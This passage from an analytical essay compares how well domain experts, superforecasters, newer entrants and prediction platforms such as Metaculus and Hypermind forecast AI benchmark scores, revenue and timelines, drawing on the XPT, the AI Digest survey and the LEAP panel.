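| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

For the three benchmarks, the figures appear to be the chance that each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Over many questions, a well-calibrated group's chances would average about 50%, and both groups were well below that. Only the Olympiad result fell outside the range to which the experts gave an 80% chance, and only just, whereas the results on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad all fell outside the superforecasters' 80% ranges.

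The median expert expected AI to win the Olympiad gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold standard in 2025, though they all failed on the sixth problem, usually the hardest. *Hurtling through 2026* records that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 the following year. AI therefore achieved a perfect score four years before the experts' median date for gold and nine years before the superforecasters'.

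Superforecasters also forecast less spending on AI training than experts did. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* that the median superforecaster expected developers to spend $35 million on the most expensive training run by 2024, and the median expert expected $60 million. In September 2024 Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both figures would prove too low, especially the superforecasters'. Superforecasters expected this spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts by 6% to 20%, while the research group Epoch AI put the growth rate at between 34% and 91%. People who expected such slow growth in spending had less reason to expect large rises in benchmark scores.

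### How strongly the results favour the experts

One way to weigh the four results is to compare the probability that each group gave to all of them together. If the questions were independent, this would be the product of the four figures:

Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031

The first product is about 65 times the second. A reader who started with even odds on which group understood AI progress better would end up more than 98% confident that the experts did.

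That is far too confident, because the rapid improvement of large language models after 2022 raised scores on all four tests. If the results are treated as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is between 2.2 and 3.7, the range in the table. A typical value of 2.8 would raise a 50% probability to about 74%.

The right figure probably lies between these extremes. Scores on MMLU rose sharply with the models of 2023, whereas the Olympiad result came two years later and relied on models trained to reason at length, so a forecaster could have foreseen the first advance and missed the second. Counting them as two pieces of evidence gives a ratio of about eight to one. This is a rough judgement, but it is more reasonable than 65 to one and still favours the experts.

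The calculation is also biased towards high forecasts, because it gives credit for the probability assigned to a score at least as high as the actual one. Someone who had confidently predicted 100% on every benchmark would have done best. A scoring rule for ranges, like the interval score, would have penalised forecasts that were too high as well as too low. All four results were above both groups' medians, so any group that leaned towards fast progress would have scored better, whether it understood AI or was just more optimistic about technology.

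### Climate technology

The questions on climate technology provide a partial check on this, because progress there was slower than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the domain experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

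In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. A general tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own technology would produce this pattern even if the AI specialists had no special insight into AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because the AI specialists still underestimated progress, and two climate questions that at most a few specialists answered are weak evidence of a general tendency. But the climate results make it harder to attribute all of the AI specialists' lead to their knowledge.

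### Accuracy across all 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Across all 38, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant.

The two groups did about equally well overall, but there could still be a real difference between them on AI. The four AI results in the table make up about a tenth of the resolved questions, so a one-point lead on each would add only about 0.1 to the average. These results give no reason to prefer either group for forecasting in general, but the AI questions should count for more when choosing forecasters for AI, even though there are fewer of them.

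Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. So the superforecasters' poor results on AI do not mean that forecasting skill is worthless. The public sample had no forecasting record or specialist knowledge and did not spend months discussing the questions.

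### Simple rules and the median forecast

The institute also compared people's forecasts with those of two mechanical rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One rule predicts that next year's figure will equal the latest one, and the other extends the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule.

The choice of questions explains part of this. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works very well on such questions, and a person who thinks hard about how things might change can easily do worse. On the AI benchmarks, predicting no change would have missed the entire rise in scores. Averaging over all 38 questions therefore favors forecasters who assume little will happen, even though that assumption fails when AI capability jumps.

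The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, a much larger difference than the one between superforecasters and experts. An improvement of that size would move a forecaster from the 50th to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

A median helps when people err in different directions. Suppose five people forecast a benchmark score of 40, 50, 60, 75 and 90, and the result is 60. Their errors average 15 points, but their median is exactly right. If each had forecast 25 points lower, at 15, 25, 35, 50 and 65, the median would be 35, an error of 25 points. The individual errors would average 24, so taking the median would gain nothing. The XPT's AI forecasts were closer to the second case. Most participants expected too little progress,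 so the median forecasts were too low as well.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term views deserved more trust. The two groups disagreed widely about the long term. The AI specialists gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of discussion had not materially changed either group's forecasts. The institute found that every correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks was close to zero.

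One reason may be that the short-run questions could hardly have separated the two camps. Karger had already noticed that the people most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts for the next few years. When forecasters agree about 2024, the events of that year can't show which of them is right about 2100.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk from every source. The organisers were testing whether this ability is an early sign of reliable long-range judgement. So far, however, participants' accuracy on the questions themselves has shown no link with either low or high estimates of risk. The experts' better results on MATH and MMLU are therefore no reason to adopt their estimate of extinction risk, nor are the results on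 green hydrogen a reason to adopt the superforecasters'.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. It includes the question about Bostrom and AGI, on which the AI specialists forecast a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Knowledge of AI and years in AI

Evidence from the XPT moderately favours people with subject knowledge. The AI specialists gave each of the four results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' estimates stayed lower even though they had better forecasting records and could read the specialists' reasoning before settling on their final answers.

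Knowledge of AI was not the only difference between the groups, and some of the other forecasts suggest that it doesn't fully explain their disagreement. The AI specialists' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The system had to meet four conditions, including passing a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a human. When Hadshar added the nuclear, biological and other experts to the AI specialists, the median was still 2046. If knowledge of AI explained the whole gap, adding these experts should have moved the median towards 2060. They may instead have shared the AI specialists' interest in catastrophic risk, or their links to Effective Altruism, though some of the general risk researchers had probably also read a good deal about AI.

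On the question about Bostrom, the AI specialists differed from the experts as a whole only in the shorter term. Their forecast for 2030 was 9%, compared with 3% for all experts, but the forecasts for 2050 were almost the same, at 46% and 45.5%. Specialist knowledge may matter more for forecasts of the next few years than of the next few decades. However, only five specialists answered, so one or two different people could have changed the result.

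These results do not show whether long experience helps, because the institute's published comparisons do not separate long-serving AI researchers from newer entrants. The analysts selected experts by publications and work history, and Karger described the group as "maybe younger on average" than the word "expert" usually suggests. If many of the AI specialists were recent arrivals, they might have outperformed the superforecasters partly because they had spent their short careers entirely on current methods. A few veterans in the group could equally explain the lead. Splitting the 32 specialists by years of experience would not settle the matter, because a question that nine of them answered would leave four or five people in each group.

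## Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 by newer entrants, established experts and superforecasters

The 2022 tournament had too few AI specialists to compare veterans with recent arrivals. A survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025 gives a better view of how newer entrants forecast. In it, 421 people, most of them recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, predicted how far AI would get by the end of that year. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. So about 58% of respondents were newer entrants, 15% had more than five years' experience, and 27% had none.

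As a group, they expected rapid progress. Half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, whereas the pooled forecast from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers gave a 50% chance of this only by 2047. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

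### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench, from the testing organisation METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 matches the performance of the code the AI system starts with, and a score of 1 matches a standard set by human experts. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. The fifth was FrontierMath. Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate.

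AI Digest updated some of the starting scores partway through the survey, and the table gives the newer figures in brackets. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the result.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
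| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Company revenue | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |

The respondents' median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, seven points too high on SWE-Bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, it missed by about 10 points on average, while predicting no change from the updated starting scores would have missed by about 30. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, individual forecasters did not beat the no-change rule across all topics.

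The errors also went in both directions. In log-odds, the forecast was 0.55 too high for SWE-Bench Verified and 0.57 too low for OSWorld. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, all four AI results were above both groups' medians.

Some of the results are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test at the end of the year differed somewhat from the one people had made forecasts about.

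The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the shortfall, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

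Respondents also did less well on other questions about AI's effects outside benchmarks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, which gives the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. The median respondent also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

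The 80% ranges were well calibrated across the five benchmarks, with about 81% containing the result. However, fewer than two in five respondents gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The share of ranges that contained the OSWorld result may also be out of date, because the official result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis.

### What the survey shows about newer entrants

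These results suggest that people can forecast benchmark scores a year ahead without long experience in AI. About 85% of the respondents were newer entrants or outsiders to the field, and the group's median forecast was close to the actual score on most benchmarks. But the survey does not show that newer entrants did better than veterans would have. Epoch AI did not compare accuracy by years of experience, so the 15% of respondents with more than five years in AI could have been the most accurate or the least accurate.

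The analysts compared respondents by when they expected machines to surpass people at every task. Those who expected it by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups scored about equally well. Individual scores ran from around −6 to 2, and the averages were −0.014 for the group with shorter timelines and +0.059 for the group with longer ones. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). High forecasts improved scores on Cybench and OSWorld but lowered them on SWE-Bench Verified, which may be why neither group did clearly better. A person's timeline is different from their tenure, since a veteran can also expect rapid progress.

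Two well-known forecasters did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. Their results are at most weak evidence that practice at forecasting matters more than years in AI, because Epoch AI named them as examples of the respondents' credentials, and other practised forecasters may have finished far lower.

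People also chose whether to take part, and readers of a newsletter about AI progress are likely to expect a lot of it. In a year of rapid progress, that expectation would improve their scores whether or not they understood the technology. But expecting a lot of progress did not always make forecasts accurate. When 15 people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), which opened in December 2024, their median forecast was 65.7%. Their middle range was 52% to 78.5%, well above the result of 40.7%.

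The change in starting figures makes the FrontierMath forecast look better than it was. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced much higher scores for its o3 model. Answers from before the announcement were far too low and later ones were slightly too high, and these errors partly offset each other, which helped bring the combined median of 40% close to the result. The starting figures also mixed two kinds of measurement. The 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own test, while the same model scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests, which determined the final result.

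A one-year forecast may particularly suit newer entrants. Companies have often already begun work on next year's models, so someone who follows current methods closely has much of the relevant information. A veteran's memory of methods that stalled might be more useful for a ten-year forecast, which this survey did not test. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026, which will provide a second one-year test.

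### Established experts on the LEAP panel

The members of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel are more senior. Murphy and colleagues report that respondents to its first survey had an average of 12 years' experience. Of the panel's 339 experts, 119 were policy specialists and 68 were economists. More than half of the 76 computer scientists were professors, and about a quarter of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The organisers also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. They send out a survey roughly every month and pay prizes for accuracy.

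In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress, and found no statistically significant difference in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%. A randomly chosen expert would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of cases.

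The kind of expertise also made little difference. Murphy and colleagues ran 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The groups were small, so moderate differences could have gone undetected, and many of the economists study AI. But if technical knowledge strongly affected expectations, computer scientists and economists should have disagreed more often.

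LEAP offers only weak evidence about the effect of tenure. The organisers reweighted the responses by years of experience, among other characteristics, and the main results did not change. But the reweighting raised average experience only from 12 years to 13, so even a sizeable effect of tenure would hardly have changed the results.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath has a main set of 300 problems and another 50 exceptionally difficult ones, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The LEAP question covers only the main set. In summer 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 75% of these problems by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that AI reached 94% by September 2026.

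This question will not formally resolve until 2031, but the best score so far cannot fall. So unless the organisers have to use their fallback rules, the experts' median forecast will be at least 19 points too low and the public's at least 44 points too low. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public gave a median of 90% or more.

People who knew the benchmark well had one clue in 2025 that progress might be faster than forecast. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that the best score on a single run was 29%, but that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by at least one model. A forecast of 75% for 2030 therefore gave the best model more than five years to score only 18 points above that combined total. The same article put the ceiling for those models at 70%, so its results gave reason to expect faster progress, but not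 a score of 94% within about a year.

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and has published his forecasts, 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The 32% may have been a forecast for the end of 2025, because the organisers asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The score at the end of 2025 was about 40%, so his forecast would have been about eight points too low. If he did mean the end of 2026, it appears to have been more than 60 points too low.

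On either reading, the figure allows a rough comparison between LEAP and the AI Digest survey. Todd describes these forecasts as more bullish than most, so the typical LEAP forecast for the end of 2025 was probably below 32%. About half a year earlier, the AI Digest respondents, most of them newer entrants, had given a median of 40% for the same date, and the result was 40.7%. This is the closest either survey comes to a direct comparison of newer entrants with established experts, and the newer entrants' group was more accurate. But most of the AI Digest respondents had seen a starting score of 24%, while LEAP's organisers showed 19%, and that alone could account for much of the difference. The comparison also rests on a single benchmark, on which the AI Digest group was partly lucky.

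Todd's other forecast, of 97% for 2030, will probably earn an excellent score because AI has already reached 94%, even though Todd did not expect it to get there so soon. This is a weakness of questions about a fixed date, since a forecaster who had the timing wrong by several years can still score well once a benchmark nears its maximum.

### Programming, open mathematical problems and revenue

LEAP's experts made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these figures in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, had expected at least 60%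 by 2030.

A reader of the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Each was worth almost seven percentage points, so the jump looks larger in percentages than it was. The four leading models had each solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two. Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems, although that figure may refer to a different model or set of problems. Either score was already far above the experts' forecast for 2026 before that year began.

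In mathematics, all the groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. OpenAI published its solution about a year after the survey. Because the groups agreed so closely, the event is almost no evidence of which group forecasts better.

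It could still separate individuals, since a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less. But some of the low figures may reflect the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and the award. Many of the respondents with low forecasts thought this nearly ruled out 2027 and 2030, so their figures do not show how soon they expected AI to find a proof.

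Forecasts of AI's commercial growth were too low as well. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work in the United States by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The organisers had shown them a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. In a later version, the share was already about 4.1% in November 2024, so forecasters who thought they were predicting a doubling had predicted almost no growth. As with AI Digest's revenue question, an outdated starting figure made the forecasters look more cautious than they were.

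### Superforecasters moved further than experts

In April and May 2026, LEAP's organisers repeated one of their first questions, about how important AI will be by 2040. Panel members answered on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards are 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times.

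| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. On some questions, superforecasters now expected faster progress than experts did. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours, as measured by METR. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition of advanced AI, superforecasters' median date had been 14 years later than AI specialists'.

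This change has more than one possible explanation. Superforecasters are practised at revising forecasts when new evidence arrives, and may have done so more readily than the experts here. They had also started lower, so the same evidence gave them more reason to move. Large revisions don't prove good judgement, since a forecaster who had been right in 2025 would not have needed them. But the figures show that the superforecasters of 2026 are no longer reliably cautious, so their record from 2022 may not predict how they will do on current questions.

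The forecasts for time horizons also seem hard to reconcile. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. However, the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly, but these suggest that the typical panel member expected progress to slow sharply soon after 2026.

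On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year (3 hours) and close to the medians for experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours). Todd had predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and judged in October that the forecast was on track.

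### Which LEAP questions have been settled

Only some of these forecasts can be judged yet. The table separates the questions on which the median forecast has already proved too low from those that are still open.

| Question | Median forecasts | Latest result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted work, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% | Settled |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% | Already exceeded |
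| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% in September 2026 | Already exceeded |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn in July 2026 | Exceeded early, year not over |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | Open, except that the public's median is too low |
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8%, public 12% | 0.27% in late 2024 | Open |
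| AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales, 2040 | Experts 25%, superforecasters 45%, public 15% | None yet | Open |

Questions with early answers make the panel look too cautious, because they include only forecasts that AI has already exceeded. A forecast of the score AI will reach by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but it cannot prove too high until 2030. Forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this bias because that date has passed, so errors in either direction can be counted.

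The groups differ most on the questions that are still open. Experts' forecast for self-driving cars' share of trips is more than twice that of superforecasters, while superforecasters expect much larger sales of AI-discovered drugs. The outcomes will be better evidence of which group to trust than the Millennium question could be. The panel's more recent forecasts will take longer to resolve. In May and June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050.

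Some questions will remain hard to interpret even after they resolve. In the first survey, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each one best matched events. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. This is a prediction of the panel's opinion and can't be read as a 23% chance of rapid progress, because someone who felt sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After critics pointed out this problem, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

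### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and ranked the groups by how well they had anticipated AI's progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were the most accurate, though slightly too optimistic. Todd also thinks highly of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. By one estimate Todd cites, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. But the scenario underestimated how much the leading AI company would earn, putting the figure at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

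FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and company revenue provide good support for the broad finding that most people expected too little progress. The ranking of the groups is less certain, because Todd compared published medians and public statements without calculating a proper score for each group, and the groups had not all answered the same questions. It is also easier to interpret a company leader's interview remark generously than a number on a LEAP form.

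Todd was also a member of the panel he was judging, and he chose which of its forecasts to discuss. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so a finding that others were too cautious supports his earlier position. But he was open about his own errors. Of his five formal forecasts, two were much too low and three were within his stated range. One of those three, that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, might turn out somewhat high.

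Ranking superforecasters below experts is consistent with the 2022 tournament, but LEAP provides only weak evidence for it. The two groups' forecasts were usually indistinguishable in 2025, they missed the Millennium result by about the same amount, and by spring 2026 the superforecasters expected AI to master eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the groups' accuracy as more questions resolve. Until they do, readers have better grounds for choosing between LEAP's two groups by which one updated its forecasts more recently than by whether its members are experts or superforecasters.

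## Platforms and prediction markets

Members of a panel such as LEAP forecast only when they are surveyed, and the organisers may not repeat a question for a year. On an aggregation platform, people can revise a forecast on any day until the question closes, which should help in a field where one new model can make a month-old forecast outdated. Most platforms let specialists and generalists forecast together and do not sort them by years in AI. Their results can therefore help assess the value of pooling forecasts, and sometimes of subject knowledge, but they provide almost no evidence on whether long experience in AI matters.

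### How a platform turns many forecasts into one

Metaculus' Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Suppose five people forecast 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, and their forecasts have weights of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 because the last two are the most recent. The ordinary median is 30%. The weights add up to 8, and their running total passes 4 at the fourth forecast, so the weighted median is 60%. After important news, the people who have reacted to it therefore count for more than those who haven't visited the site for months. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the Community Prediction on average gives higher probabilities than individuals do to the events that end up happening.

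Metaculus has also calculated a figure called the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with better records. It then "extremises" the result, moving it further from 50% to correct for a crowd's tendency to be too cautious. One way to do this is to multiply the log-odds by a constant. Multiplying by 1.5 turns 70% into 78% and 10% into less than 4%. If the crowd gives a capability jump a 10% chance and the jump happens, this adjustment worsens the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.93. Metaculus staff found that on the numerical AI questions with the worst scores, the crowd had been overconfident and extremising made it more so.

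If a prediction market contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 10 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to gain 30 cents per contract. Buying pushes the price up until traders no longer expect to profit. Traders who stake more money have more influence on the price, whatever their qualifications, though those who are often wrong tend to run out of money. Hypermind runs such markets and also paid contests, in which each forecaster draws a probability distribution for a quantity such as a benchmark score and earns a share of the prize under a proper scoring rule.

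Who makes the forecasts seems to matter more than which of these methods is used. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares prediction markets with "prediction polls", in which people state probabilities and an organiser combines them. With either method, a small crowd of top performers beat a crowd of lesser forecasters three times its size, and the gap between the crowds was much larger than the gap between the methods. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) likewise found that a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots did far better than a team of all 274.

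### The 2021 Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned Hypermind to forecast the best scores AI systems would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Besides MATH and MMLU, the benchmarks were Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos, and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 in which an adversary alters the pictures to fool the system.

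| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score when they made their forecasts was 6.9%. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, they thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20%, but the result was about 50%. In log-odds, they expected a rise of about 0.7, and the actual rise was 2.6, nearly four times as large. On MMLU, the actual rise was a little under twice the expected one. They had also predicted 52% on MATH for June 2025, so AI reached roughly that level three years earlier than they expected.

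The size of the MATH error depended on when Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%. Google released it on the day of the deadline. If it had waited one more day, the question would have resolved at about 7%, and the same forecast would have been almost six points too high. The underestimate would then have become clear a year later, when the 2023 forecast of 21% resolved. When a platform has only a few questions with fixed dates, its apparent bias can depend on when a company chooses to announce a result.

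Low pay and poor software may have contributed. The prize for each benchmark was $5,000 across all four years, or about $20 per person for each yearly question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could draw, which would have made some ranges too narrow. But better pay and software did not produce a good forecast. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, and the group used software without that limit. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

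Steinhardt had expected even less progress. When the forecasts came in, he wrote that the 52% for 2025 surprised him and that he was not sure his own range would have reached 50%. Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, therefore did worse than a crowd of mostly generalist forecasters. He suspected that most of his colleagues would have done even worse, because they usually expected slower progress than he did, but none of them had published a forecast that could confirm this.

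### A specialist against two platforms

In July 2022, after seeing these results, Steinhardt wrote his own probability distributions for June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. Metaculus and Hypermind forecasters answered the same questions, which allows a rare direct comparison between a specialist and two platforms. He reviews the comparison in *AI forecasting two years in*.

The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly lower than Steinhardt had expected (the 41st percentile of his distribution). OpenAI's GPT-4 set the best MMLU score, 86.4%, which was higher than he had expected (the 66th percentile). The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were very similar to his but a little higher, and he judges that the crowd did slightly better overall.

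Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, where their range was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result. But on MMLU the result was far outside their distribution, even though their question closed four weeks after he published his forecasts. In July he had already called their median of 72.5% too low. He calculated that a model could reach 74.2% by combining Google's Minerva's training in mathematics and science with the better balance between model size and amount of training data in DeepMind's Chinchilla. Hypermind's median for a year ahead was therefore below what known methods could probably have achieved already.

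Steinhardt based his MATH forecast partly on a list of possible improvements. He thought a better way of choosing among a model's many attempted answers could add eight points, more training on mathematics about five, and better prompting three to five. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, but the actual gain was 19. Most of the improvements he listed occurred, with roughly the effects he expected, but he had forgotten that developers also train larger models on more data. Subject knowledge can prevent this sort of error. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger general-purpose models rather than methods aimed at the test.

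Metaculus shows that a crowd whose members were not selected for expertise can match such a specialist. But machine-learning researchers can forecast on Metaculus too, and their answers enter the median, so this does not show that subject knowledge is unnecessary. Like LEAP, the platforms lack forecasts from some of the best-informed people. One participant in the Hypermind contest later wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

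Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself joint first, followed by the AI experts from the XPT, its superforecasters and, last, Hypermind. The order is plausible, but he was judging his own work, and the XPT groups had forecast 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to grade them partly against later Metaculus forecasts. He acknowledges that he had only two results against which to check his own forecasts. Both fell in the middle half of his distributions, which would happen one time in four to a calibrated forecaster and more often to someone whose ranges were too wide.

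The change between his two attempts is more informative about experience. In 2021 Steinhardt expected less progress than Hypermind's crowd, but he clearly outperformed it in the forecasts he made in 2022. One more year in the field can hardly explain that. In between, he had seen a large forecasting miss, studied recent results and published numerical forecasts. He attributes the better showing of experts in general partly to effort, because his earlier impression of them came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were written down and some carried small rewards. His median for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as that of the XPT's AI experts, but his range was wider, which he credits to his practice at calibration.

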